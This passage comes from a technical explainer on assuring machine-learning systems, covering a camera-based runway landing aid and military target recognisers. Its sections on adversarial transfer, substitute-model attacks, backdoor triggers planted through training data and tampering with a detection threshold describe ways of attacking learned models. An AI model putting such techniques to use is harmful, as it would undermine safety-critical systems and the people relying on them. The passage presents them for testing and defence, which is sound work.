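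EASA and Daedalean proposed a *W-shaped process* to fill the gap. Engineers draw the usual development process as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The new process adds a second V for the data and training. Developers define what images the system will encounter, collect examples, train the network and evaluate it on images not used in its development. They then evaluate it again on the aircraft's computer, because compressing a network to fit that computer can change its outputs.

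### From the aircraft down to the network

The landing system works in five steps:

1. The camera takes a picture of 12.3 million pixels.
2. A first network marks any runways in the picture, and the pilot or the flight plan selects one.
3. A second network receives a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around that runway. It estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, such as the angle between its edges and the point where they would meet.
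4. Ordinary software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and orientation, using the runway's width from a database.
5. A filter smooths the results over time and calculates how far the aircraft is from the *glide slope*, the straight path down to the runway.

The system's operational domain is limited to approaches to paved, marked runways in daylight, with visibility above 4 kilometres and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. The system is meant to give guidance from 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) to 0.3 nautical miles (0.6 kilometres) before the runway, and it must never mistake a taxiway, an access road or a closed runway for an open one.

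Engineers derive the network's requirements from what could go wrong for the aircraft. Guidance can disappear or be wrong, and either can happen with or without a warning. For each of the two cases without a warning, Balduzzi and colleagues drew a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of causes that could produce the failure. How serious an error is depends on who or what acts on it. In daylight, a pilot who can see the runway can ignore a wrong indication on a display, but the same error may cause an aircraft that lands itself to fly into the ground.

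Suppose that a self-landing aircraft makes one landing per flight hour, and that wrong guidance without a warning always causes a crash. Such guidance must then occur on fewer than one landing in a billion. If the network is seriously wrong on one landing in 1,000, the rest of the system has to catch all but one in a million of those errors. Engineers might combine a monitor that misses one error in 1,000 with a comparison against satellite navigation that also misses one in 1,000. The network itself can then be seriously wrong on up to one landing in 1,000, a limit that a tester can check with 3,000 error-free landings.

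The developer still has to define "seriously wrong" in terms of errors in the network's six outputs, and this can affect the design. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against relying only on the runway's four corners, because trees can hide them and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in the estimated height.

Some errors come from outside the network. A runway looks half as wide from twice as far away, so the system calculates distance by dividing the runway's true width, which it takes from a database, by its apparent width. If the database width is 5% too small, the estimated distance will also be 5% too small, however accurate the network is. In a test flight, the database width was slightly wrong, so the system placed the aircraft a little too close to the runway and a little too low. Its estimate of the descent angle stayed within 0.3 degrees because the distance and the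 height were wrong in the same proportion.

### What a generalisation bound promises

EASA (2020) called a "generalisation guarantee" crucial to its approach. This is a mathematical statement that a network will do nearly as well on new images as on the ones its developers used. Balduzzi and colleagues give the typical form:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

E_in is the network's average error on the training images, and E_out is its expected error on new images from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training images are representative enough that E_in and E_out differ by less than ε. In principle, a developer can make ε as small as they like by using more training images.

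With realistic amounts of data, however, the margin can be too large to mean anything. Take the simplest bound, for errors that lie between 0 and 1. If someone fixes a network in advance and runs it on n independent images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that its average error on them is too low by more than ε at e^(−2nε²) at most. But training selects the network because it does well on those images, and this favours networks that do better on them than they would on others. To allow for this, we add up the probabilities for all M networks that training could have selected, which gives M·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for the margin gives

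ε = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has M = 2^32,000,000 possible versions, so ln M is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin ε is 3.3. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless. A margin of 0.01 would require about 111 billion images.

Sharper bounds give more weight to the networks that training is likely to produce. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained one of the first informative bounds for a modern type of network. On a simplified task with handwritten digits, the upper bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the measured rate on test images was about 3%.

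A separate test set gives a much smaller margin, because M then counts only the finished networks that the developers compare on it. With 20 networks and 10,000 independent images, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.017. That is useful for describing ordinary performance, but it is 17 million times larger than one in a billion.

A bound on the average error allows rare, large errors. Suppose a developer has proved that the average error in the descent angle is at most 0.12 degrees. Up to 4% of images could still have an error of 3 degrees, since 4% of 3 is 0.12. The requirement for the aircraft concerns how often such errors occur and how long they last, and the average doesn't determine either.

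The number of images can overstate the amount of evidence too. At 70 knots, an aircraft takes 87 seconds to fly from 2 nautical miles to 0.3, and the camera takes about 525 pictures of nearly the same scene, so the network's errors on them are not independent. A data set with 525,000 images from 1,000 approaches is therefore closer to 1,000 independent trials than to 525,000, and the effective number is even lower if many of the approaches were to the same runway.

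Finally, the guarantee covers only new images from the same distribution. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat it.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

In March 2021, Daedalean demonstrated a prototype on two flights with 18 approaches to airports on Florida's Atlantic coast. FAA researchers on board watched its output. The system gave useful guidance on most approaches, including several to runways that were not in its training data. On the first approach, its estimates stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite position for most of the descent.

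It also made several kinds of error:

- On two approaches to an unfamiliar runway, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. Its own estimate of its uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance.
- During deliberately sharp turns, it lost the runway for a few seconds. The onboard computer was slow and could run the runway detector only every 1.4 seconds.
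- In the evening, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect.
- While the aircraft was cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river as a runway. Two bridges across the river looked like the runway's ends.

The river was the only thing the system wrongly presented as a runway. The *out-of-distribution detector*, which is meant to detect images unlike those the developers planned for, was switched off because it was unfinished. A pilot would also have noticed the mistake immediately. But the river shows that a network can fail on an image that no reasonable test set of runways would contain.

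The flights were a demonstration and could not support a claim about rare failures. Even if we count none of the 18 approaches as seriously misleading, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such approaches is about 15%. That figure assumes the approaches were independent, but many were to the same few runways on the same day.

### Monitors, fallbacks and false alarms

The National Academies conclude that engineers will have to design systems that meet the target even though their learned components can't. They suggest mechanisms that detect faults, and additional sensors such as radar and lidar, which can work well when a camera-based network fails. If the system detects an error, it can switch to a fallback, which for a landing aircraft usually means climbing away to try again or using another source of guidance.

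A monitor can check the input, as Daedalean's out-of-distribution detector does. Cima and colleagues consider this check essential because the performance guarantees hold only for inputs from the right distribution. But the check is hard to validate. The National Academies point out that detecting new situations depends on assumptions that nobody can verify before deployment, since the training data must already vary in all the ways that matter.

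Another type of monitor checks the network's output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates known points on the runway, such as corners and markings, and estimates its own uncertainty. An algorithm then looks for outliers among its outputs. Such checks are possible because four corners give eight image coordinates, while an aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner of a runway of known size, usually no aircraft position and orientation would match all four predicted corners. The check misses errors that are consistent with one another, such as when the network mistakes a river and two bridges for a runway of the same proportions.

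Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose the network is seriously wrong on one approach in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99% of these errors but also gives a warning on 1% of good approaches. A million approaches would then divide as follows:

| | Network right | Network seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9,990 | 990 |
| No warning | 989,010 | 10 |

The monitor reduces unannounced errors from 1,000 to 10 per million approaches, but 91% of its warnings are false. Each false warning may make the aircraft break off a good landing, which carries some risk, and pilots who see many of them may start to ignore the monitor. A stricter monitor would miss fewer errors but give more false alarms. Reducing unannounced errors to one per billion approaches would require other safeguards to catch all but one in 10,000 of the errors the monitor misses.

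A pilot can monitor this system well, because the display draws the estimated outline of the runway over the camera picture. The system calculates the aircraft's position from this outline, so if the drawn edges match the real ones, the position is correct as long as the runway database is also correct. A wrong width in the database changes the calculated distance without moving the outline, so checking the outline won't reveal the error. An aircraft without a pilot loses this check, and formal verification cannot replace it, because nobody can write a formula that specifies which pictures contain a runway.

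### Why separate channels fail together

Engineers call each independent-looking route to an answer a *channel*. If two channels, A and B, each fail on one landing in 1,000, the probability that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the failures are independent, B fails in 1 in 1,000 of the cases where A fails, and both fail together in one case in a million. If B instead fails in a tenth of the cases where A fails, both fail together in one case in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Each channel would still pass a test of its own failure rate. The second channel is still worth having, because a system that fails only when both channels fail is ten times more reliable than either alone, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of 1,000.

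This can happen even if the channels share no components. Suppose that 1% of landings are into a low sun, and that each channel fails on 10% of these and on no other landings. Each channel then fails on one landing in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently of each other in low sun, both fail on 10% of 10% of 1% of landings, or one in 10,000. Channels fail together more often than independence predicts whenever the same cases are difficult for them, a mechanism Eckhardt and Lee described for ordinary software in 1985.

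Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

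Neural networks have more in common than those programs did. Balduzzi and colleagues planned to run an *ensemble*, several networks that do the same task, and combine their outputs because, they note, the networks' errors "might be different and/or uncorrelated". They also use disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. This works for errors that come from random differences in training, but not for an error that all the networks learned from the same images. If none of the training pictures contained a river with bridges, every network could mistake one for a runway, and their agreement would increase the system's confidence in the wrong answer.

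Separately trained networks can share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that many images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on different pictures. Attackers can use this *transfer* against a model they can't inspect. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues sent queries to a classifier that a company ran online, trained a substitute network on its answers and built adversarial examples against the substitute. The original classifier got 84% of them wrong. One explanation for transfer is that networks trained on similar data learn the same fine patterns, or non-robust features, and so have the same weakness.

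An attack that fools one network does not always fool another. The attacker that beat the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, when used without further training against another Go program, Leela Zero, won only 6%. But an engineer who adds a second network to protect against attackers cannot assume it will stop even half of the attacks that fool the first.

Channels that measure different things are a better choice. Glare that blinds a camera has no effect on satellite navigation, and jamming a satellite signal doesn't change the camera's picture of the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues present their system as a backup for landings when satellite navigation fails. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* describes research projects that combine cameras with satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which track motion from within the aircraft. Many airliners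 already have cameras to help the crew, but these rarely receive "operational credit", which is permission to do things that the aircraft couldn't do without them.

Different sensors can still fail from the same cause. Satellite guidance needs the runway's coordinates and Daedalean's system needs its width, and both may come from the same database. Entering the wrong runway could therefore give both channels wrong data. In the Florida tests, the system also used satellite position to help select the runway at the start, so a wrong position could have made it select the wrong one. Shared software caused the same kind of problem on the road when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup.

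To find out how strongly two channels depend on each other, a tester has to observe one when the other fails. Suppose a developer wants to show that B fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of A's failures. By the rule of three, A must fail 3,000 times without B failing too. If A fails once in 1,000 landings, that takes three million landings. Three channels that each fail once in 1,000 landings would all fail together once in a billion landings if they were independent. But, as Butler and Finelli objected, demonstrating their independence takes about as much testing as demonstrating the one-in-a-billion rate directly.

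A targeted search requires less testing. The developer can look for images on which the camera network fails, then check in simulation whether the monitor and the other sensors would catch each error. The developer can easily produce three thousand such cases. They can reveal shared weaknesses, but they don't give P(B given A) for real landings because they may not resemble the failures that will occur in use.

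### Intervals that are right on average

The National Academies want learned components to quantify their uncertainty for each input, so that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy and high uncertainty triggers a fallback. *Conformal prediction* is a widely used method that adds a guarantee to the output of any network, without assumptions about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. To build an interval around the estimated descent angle, a developer would:

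1. Set aside n images with known angles that played no part in training.
2. Run the network on each one and record the size of its error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new image, report the network's estimate plus or minus q.

The true angle then lies in the interval with probability at least 1 − α. For example, with 999 images and α = 1%, q is the 990th smallest error. If q is 0.4 degrees, the system reports its estimate plus or minus 0.4 degrees, and this interval contains the true angle with probability at least 99%.

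The proof assumes only that the new image and the 999 others are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally probable. Images drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable. If the images are exchangeable, the new image's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being one of the ten largest.

This 99% is an average over all images. Suppose 2% of images have strong glare. If the interval contains the true angle for 99.9% of clear images and 55% of images with glare, the overall coverage is 99%, as guaranteed. During an approach into the sun, though, the interval would miss the true angle in 45% of images while the system still reported 99% confidence. Developers can make the interval wider whenever the network predicts a larger error. This often helps, but it depends on the network predicting larger errors for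 difficult images, and the guarantee still holds only on average.

No method can give a 99% guarantee for each individual image under every possible distribution unless its intervals are, on average, infinitely wide. A finite sample almost certainly contains no second copy of a particular image, so without further assumptions the data place no limit on the error for that image. This result was already known when Barber, Candès and colleagues examined the question in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019).

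Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee, which covers every group of images that makes up at least a share δ of the total. A developer can achieve it by raising the overall coverage to 1 − αδ. For example, if the method misses at most one image in 10,000 overall, it can't miss more than 1% of any group that makes up at least 1% of images, because those misses alone would exceed the total. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the distribution. Raising the coverage this way widens the intervals for every image, including the easy ones.

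A developer who knows that glare matters can set aside enough glare images to calculate a separate q for them. This gives the right coverage for glare, but not for a difficulty nobody has thought of.

Conformal prediction doesn't avoid the limit on testing either. The position in step 3 must be no larger than n, or the interval becomes infinitely wide. An error probability of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 images, and one in a billion requires at least 999,999,999. These images must also be exchangeable with those the network receives in use, which rules out long runs of pictures from the same approach or a move to an airport unlike those in the sample.

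### Aviation rules so far

Regulators have not yet settled what evidence will be enough. EASA published its first plan for AI in February 2020, with phases that run to 2035. In April 2021 it issued guidance for "Level 1" applications, which assist a human, and used Daedalean's landing system as an example. AIN's *EASA Addresses AI Implementation in Updated Concept Paper* (2024) reports on a revised version that also uses the system as an example. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first proposal for formal rules. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (February 2026) still described EASA's framework as under development.

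The industry standard is also late. In 2019, SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, and EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI. The committee is writing a single standard, named both ARP6983 and ED-324, on how to develop and assure aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected a process standard from the committee by the end of 2022. By August 2025 the committee had published a list of concerns and a taxonomy, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for the standard itself. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still lists ED-324 as under development.

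The FAA has been exploring a more flexible approach. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues applied it to an AI system that lines up an aircraft with a runway. The approach lets developers replace a fixed list of steps with an argument, from explicit premises, that the system has certain "overarching properties": its specification describes what people need, the system meets that specification, and anything else it does has no unacceptable effect on safety. Each premise needs its own evidence. For a landing system with two channels, one premise would be that the channels rarely fail together, and a reviewer could ask for the data behind it.

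## A military target recogniser: testing against a mission's requirements

A military target recogniser is a program that looks for weapons or vehicles in images from a drone, aircraft or satellite. Its opponents may deliberately alter a scene to make it fail, whereas a landing system has to cope with glare and fog, but its testers can assume that nobody will repaint the runway for that purpose. The recogniser's requirement also comes from a mission, for example to detect 90% of the missile launchers in an area.

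### What the Air Force's 25% measured

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test that an experimental target recogniser had failed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

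Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense* (2021) repeated Defense One's headline in its 13 December news summary. The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, though the headline makes it sound like a test score that fell to 25%. The 25% was a spoken estimate, and Simpson didn't say how many images it came from. If the program got five out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%, still far below 90%.

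The false confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. An operator who believed the program would expect about ten errors in 100 answers, but there were about 75. He blamed the training data. Mary Cummings told Defense One that such failures occur when most of the training data come from one type of sensor or viewpoint. More varied data are hard to get, because photographs of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to collect than photographs of pedestrians.

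Defense One calls the change in conditions "a subtle tweak", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result can't show which of them caused the errors.

It also shows why a requirement has to state its conditions. Suppose a recogniser detects 99% of launchers from an oblique angle and 25% from overhead. It meets a 90% requirement only if no more than about 12% of the views are from overhead, so the requirement has no definite meaning unless it states the mix of views.

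### From a requirement to a number of trials

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Air Force, describes the two stages in which the US armed forces traditionally test a new system. *Developmental testing* checks the system against its technical specifications. *Operational testing* then checks whether ordinary military users can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close to combat as possible. A master plan sets in advance the thresholds the system must meet.

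The calculation for a requirement of 90% detection is the same as for the rule of three. A recogniser that detects exactly 90% of launchers has a probability of 0.9ⁿ of completing n independent trials without a miss. For 16 trials this probability is 18.5%, so 16 trials without a miss give at least 80% confidence that the recogniser meets the requirement. For 29 trials it is 4.7%, so 29 without a miss give 95% confidence.

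A test that allows no misses also fails many good systems. Allowing one or two makes the test fairer but longer:

| Misses allowed | Trials for 80% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence | Chance that a recogniser with 97% detection passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 29 | 41% |
| 1 | 29 | 46 | 60% |
| 2 | 42 | 61 | 72% |

These numbers are small enough for live tests, even though each trial may need an aircraft, a crew and a realistic target. But the trials have to be independent, and 29 pictures of one launcher from a single flight are closer to one trial than to 29.

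Requiring detection alone is also too weak, since a program can detect every launcher by labelling every vehicle a launcher. Suppose an area contains ten launchers and 990 other vehicles. A recogniser that finds nine of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other vehicles reports about 19 launchers, and more than half of these reports are wrong. The National Academies note that the right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the mission. Choosing targets for weapons may call for few false alarms even if that means more misses, while surveillance may call for the opposite.

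### Testing a few points and interpolating

A mission covers many combinations of distance, weather and angle, and 29 trials in each would be too many. Testers instead use *designed experiments*, in which they vary several conditions together according to a plan. Two distances, two weather conditions and two angles make eight combinations, and four trials in each make 32. Testers measure the effect of weather by comparing the 16 trials in clear weather with the 16 in rain, and they use the same 32 trials to measure the effects of distance and angle. Such an experiment could have shown whether the sensor, the angle or the number of missiles caused the failure that Simpson described.

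Testers then fit a curve to the results to predict performance between the tested points. This is reasonable for a radar because the strength of an echo falls smoothly, with the fourth power of the distance. Moving a target from 10 to 12 kilometres away roughly halves the echo, and moving it to 15 kilometres reduces the echo to about a fifth of its original strength. A radar that works well at 10 and 15 kilometres should therefore also work at 12. Similarly, a bomb's landing point shifts gradually as the release height increases.

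A neural network may have no such regularity. The table gives invented detection rates for a radar and for a network that looks for launchers in images. The testers try only the four corners, which combine a distance of 4 or 6 kilometres with an angle of 30 or 50 degrees below the horizontal.

| Angle | Radar, 4 km | Radar, 5 km | Radar, 6 km | Network, 4 km | Network, 5 km | Network, 6 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
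| 30° | 98% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| 40° | 97% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 6% | 95% |
| 50° | 96% | 95% | 94% | 96% | 95% | 94% |

Both systems have the same detection rates at the corners, so even a million trials there would not tell them apart. In the centre, the radar detects about 96% of launchers and the network only 6%, but a curve fitted to the corners, which average 96%, would predict about 96% for both. If all nine combinations are equally common in the mission, the radar detects 96% of launchers overall, and the network detects 86% and fails the requirement.

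Interpolation needs a limit on how fast performance can change. If the detection rate changes by at most L percentage points per degree, then d degrees from a tested angle it differs from the measured rate by at most

L × d

For the radar in the table, L is 0.1, so a result of 97% guarantees at least 96% ten degrees away. The network falls from 97% to 6% over ten degrees, so its L is at least 9.1, and a result of 97% can't guarantee more than 6% ten degrees away. Engineers can derive L for a radar from physics, but they usually have no useful value of L for a large network.

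A good design includes a point in the centre, which would have revealed this gap, but a gap could as easily be at 35 degrees and 4.5 kilometres. Testing ten conditions at three levels each already takes 59,049 combinations, and still leaves untested space between them. Detection rates averaged over many different scenes probably change more smoothly than a network's answers to single images, so designed experiments remain a good way to map ordinary performance, but they are weak evidence that there are no small gaps.

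Small gaps may not matter if the requirement is about the average. Thirty-two random test points have a 72% chance of missing a gap that covers 1% of the conditions, but such a gap lowers the overall detection rate by at most one percentage point.

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that it takes a lot of test data to describe how an AI system performs across its range of operating conditions, while military tests usually have small samples. They propose combining evidence from simulations and tests that vary in realism. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *fusion based target recognition systems* cites the large number of possible conditions as a reason to test recognisers on synthetic images and scale models.

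Artificial data let testers fill in the grid cheaply, but performance on them may not carry over to the real world. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* gives an example from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research. The agency's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the agency put the program in a real aircraft, the manoeuvres that had impressed its developers often made the safety pilots switch it off.

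### An enemy who chooses the conditions

A gap that covers 1% of conditions can cause most of the failures if an enemy knows about it. How often the recogniser fails then depends partly on the enemy, as KataGo's failure rate depends on its opponent, and partly on the choices the recogniser's users make.

Suppose a missile crew can leave its launcher uncovered, put a net over it, or paint it with a pattern that confuses the recogniser. The planner of a drone flight can approach obliquely or from overhead. These are the detection rates:

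| Approach | Uncovered | Net | Painted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| Overhead | 90% | 40% | 85% |

In a test on uncovered launchers, the recogniser would detect at least 90% of them whether the drone approached obliquely or flew overhead. In combat, a crew that knows the drone always approaches obliquely will paint the launcher, and detection will fall to 30%. If the drone always flies overhead, the crew will use a net, and detection will fall to 40%.

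The planner can do better by choosing the drone's approach at random. If the drone approaches obliquely with probability q, it detects (40 + 40q)% of launchers under nets and (85 − 55q)% of painted ones. The two rates are equal when q is 45/95, or about 47%. The drone then detects 59% of launchers whichever covering the crew chooses, and more if the crew leaves them uncovered.

Random testing can measure each of the six rates in the table if someone thought of the net and the pattern beforehand. The 59% holds only for these three options, and the crew may come up with a fourth. A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, has the job of finding it before the enemy does.

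### What the Air Force study found and recommended

The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test AI. It said one basic difficulty was knowing "what requirements to test against", partly because a fielded model's behaviour can change as it learns from new data. The committee defined a component as robust if it still meets the mission's requirements when the environment varies, so a classifier that resists tiny pixel changes but fails in fog isn't robust.

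The committee considered enemies who break into the network and alter the training data, the model or its inputs, and enemies who have no computer access but use camouflage, concealment and deception. It found that existing defences stopped known attacks but not new ones. It recommended a permanent AI red team to discover attacks, which testers would then run against the actual system. It also wanted research into how much ordinary performance a model loses when developers make it resistant to attack, because nobody understood this trade-off well, even on standard data sets.

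Restricting access to the model protects it less than the study suggests. The study finds that published attacks need unrestricted access, which normal military protections make unlikely, but it also acknowledges that an attacker can develop an attack on a more accessible model and use it against the real one. Attackers can also use camouflage, which doesn't require access to a computer.

*Backdoors* are harder to test for. An attacker who can alter the training data can train the model to behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a vehicle. The committee considers it impossible in practice to test every trigger. Stickers with a five-by-five grid of black or white squares alone allow 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns. The committee therefore wants strict control of the training data, and monitors to detect a drop in performance during use. Testers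 would build a backdoor into a copy of the model, trigger it and check that the monitor detects the drop.

Strictly, trial results apply only to the version of the model tested, and updates may be frequent. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told an audience that AI updates may come within "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At one live trial a day, 29 trials take about a month, by which time the model may have changed. For systems that can cause deaths, the committee wanted a short operational test before each substantial update, possibly in simulation. It expected later updates to need less testing, depending on how much had changed.

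The Pentagon's rules already required some of this. A January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the director of operational testing to evaluate whether such weapons have passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. It doesn't specify how many trials or what kind of search would be enough. When a National Academies committee reported later that year, the director's office had not yet published formal guidance for testing AI across the armed forces. One of its officials told the committee that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI, and asked, "How much testing is enough?" The committee also found that the office lacked the staff and expertise to put its plans into practice.

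### Sandia's red-team procedure

Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, describe how such a red team could work. They are at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and adapt an eight-step procedure from computer security:

1. Agree on the goal, the rules and the attacker's assumed abilities.
2. Assemble a team that includes experts in machine learning, attacks on it and the mission.
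3. Collect information from documents, developers and public sources.
4. Find every point where someone could affect the model, from the sensor to the display.
5. Identify weaknesses and plan tests of them.
6. Carry out the attacks and performance tests.
7. Work out what each failure would do to the mission.
8. Report the results, possible remedies and anything the team could not assess.

The team examines the network, the software around it and the network's performance on data from the place of use. Examining the software matters because an attacker may not need an adversarial example. For example, a recogniser might report a launcher when its score exceeds a threshold of 0.5, which is stored in a configuration file. An intruder who changes the threshold to 0.99 could make the recogniser miss most launchers without altering the network or any image. A test of the network alone would not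 detect the change.

The seventh step is to connect an error to its consequences. Missing a launcher may matter little if another sensor detects it a minute later, but the recogniser labelling a bus as a launcher may matter a great deal if a weapon is already on its way.

Smith and colleagues also provide a risk scale. One of its signs of high risk is training and test data that don't represent the inputs the model will receive in use. The Air Force recogniser had this problem, and a reviewer could have noticed it before the test by comparing the sensors and angles.

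But that comparison requires access to the data. Smith and colleagues rate access to the training and evaluation data as "critical" for assessing performance, meaning that an assessment without it can't be satisfactory. Seif and colleagues note that the Pentagon may not have access to a company's data and may be unable to share its own secret images with the company. A purchaser who wants a proper assessment should therefore write access to the data into the contract.

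The procedure thoroughly covers where to look, but it doesn't specify how long to search or what failure rate to accept. Two red teams could follow all eight steps and reach different conclusions because one was better at finding attacks. As with any targeted search, readers can judge a report of no serious weakness only if it states the team's access, time and methods.

### The case against making the model robust

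A purchaser may not need a model that resists attacks, even if attacks are possible. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies would lose more from a robust model's lower accuracy than they would gain from its resistance to attack.

Their cost model compares an ordinary model with accuracy A and a robust one with accuracy A − z. Attackers alter a share p of all inputs. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error that an attacker causes costs cₐ. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others. The expected costs per input are

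ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, these are equal when z = pA. When A is 95% and attackers alter 1% of inputs, the robust model can therefore lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. The robust photograph classifiers in *VanillaBench* lost between 4.8 and 7.8 points. Under the same assumption about harm, and with A still at 95%, a loss of 5 points would be worthwhile only if attackers altered more than 5.3% of inputs.

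If extra training costs come to D per input, an error must cost at least D/(pA − z) to justify the robust model. When z is larger than pA, no error cost is high enough. Raff and colleagues say robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Their estimate may be too pessimistic, because adversarial training with ten search steps per batch takes only about 11 times as much.

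Their assumption about robust models, however, is too optimistic. The best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* still failed on at least 36% of attacked pictures. If a robust model fails that often and loses 5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs, the share of inputs that must be attacks for it to break even rises from 5.3% to 7.2%. This strengthens the case against robustness for most companies.

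Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers often have easier options and defenders have cheaper ones. Someone could wear a hat with a printed pattern that defeats face recognition, but the hat would attract attention. A company can restrict who may use its model, check random samples of the model's answers by hand and retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working. In one evaluation they cite, attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

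For a military recogniser, the same formulas can give the opposite answer. If an enemy disguises half of its launchers, p is 50%. A robust model with 47.5% accuracy would then match an ordinary one with 95%, assuming all errors are equally harmful. If only 1% of inputs are attacked, but errors from attacks do 100 times as much harm as ordinary ones, the robust model breaks even at about 47% accuracy.

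In the published version of their paper, Raff and colleagues stress that their ratings describe an average company and that a particular organisation may face a more serious threat. They recommend robust models mainly where attackers have stolen the model or its data, or where the product itself gives attackers a copy to study. A drone that crashed in enemy territory could also give the enemy a copy of its recogniser.

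A cost model can show that a robust recogniser would be valuable, but developers still have to build one. Training a recogniser to resist small pixel changes gives little reason to expect that it will also resist nets, decoys or smoke. Some cheaper defences suit the military well. For example, a painted pattern that hides a launcher from a network may make it more conspicuous to a human analyst, so sending analysts a random sample of images could reveal the deception.

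### One requirement as four testable statements

The requirement "The recogniser shall detect 90% of enemy missile launchers" doesn't specify the conditions, the enemy's abilities or the consequences of an error. A purchaser could replace it with four statements. The numbers here are illustrations, since the right ones depend on the mission.

1. **Rate.** In daylight, between 3 and 8 kilometres away and 20 to 60 degrees below the horizontal, the recogniser detects at least 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm on fewer than one in 1,000 other vehicles. Testers draw sites and conditions with the frequencies in the mission plan, and show both figures with 95% confidence for the current sensor and software.
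2. **Search.** A red team with a copy of the program, 30 days and any camouflage that a crew could apply in an hour finds no conditions in this domain where detection is below 60%.
3. **Severity.** No output of the recogniser can direct a weapon outside an area that a commander has approved, or release one without a person's confirmation.
4. **Fallback.** If the sensor, distance, angle or light is outside the domain, the system withholds its answer and sends the image to an analyst. It does the same for at least 95% of a set of unfamiliar images that the developer has never seen.

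To support the stated rate, the recogniser must be tested on 29 launchers at separate sites without a miss, and on 3,000 other vehicles without a false alarm. If the mission requires a 90% detection rate in each of four types of terrain, testers need 29 launchers in each, or 116 in total. They can use a designed experiment to find out which conditions matter, but the trials that support the stated rate should be a random sample from the domain.

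A red team should run new trials in the worst condition it finds, because a search over many conditions will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose the team tries 100 conditions, with ten trials in each, and the true detection rate is 90% in all of them. There is a 72% chance that at least one condition will have six or fewer detections. Six detections in six new trials in the worst condition would show with 95% confidence that the detection rate there is at least 60%.

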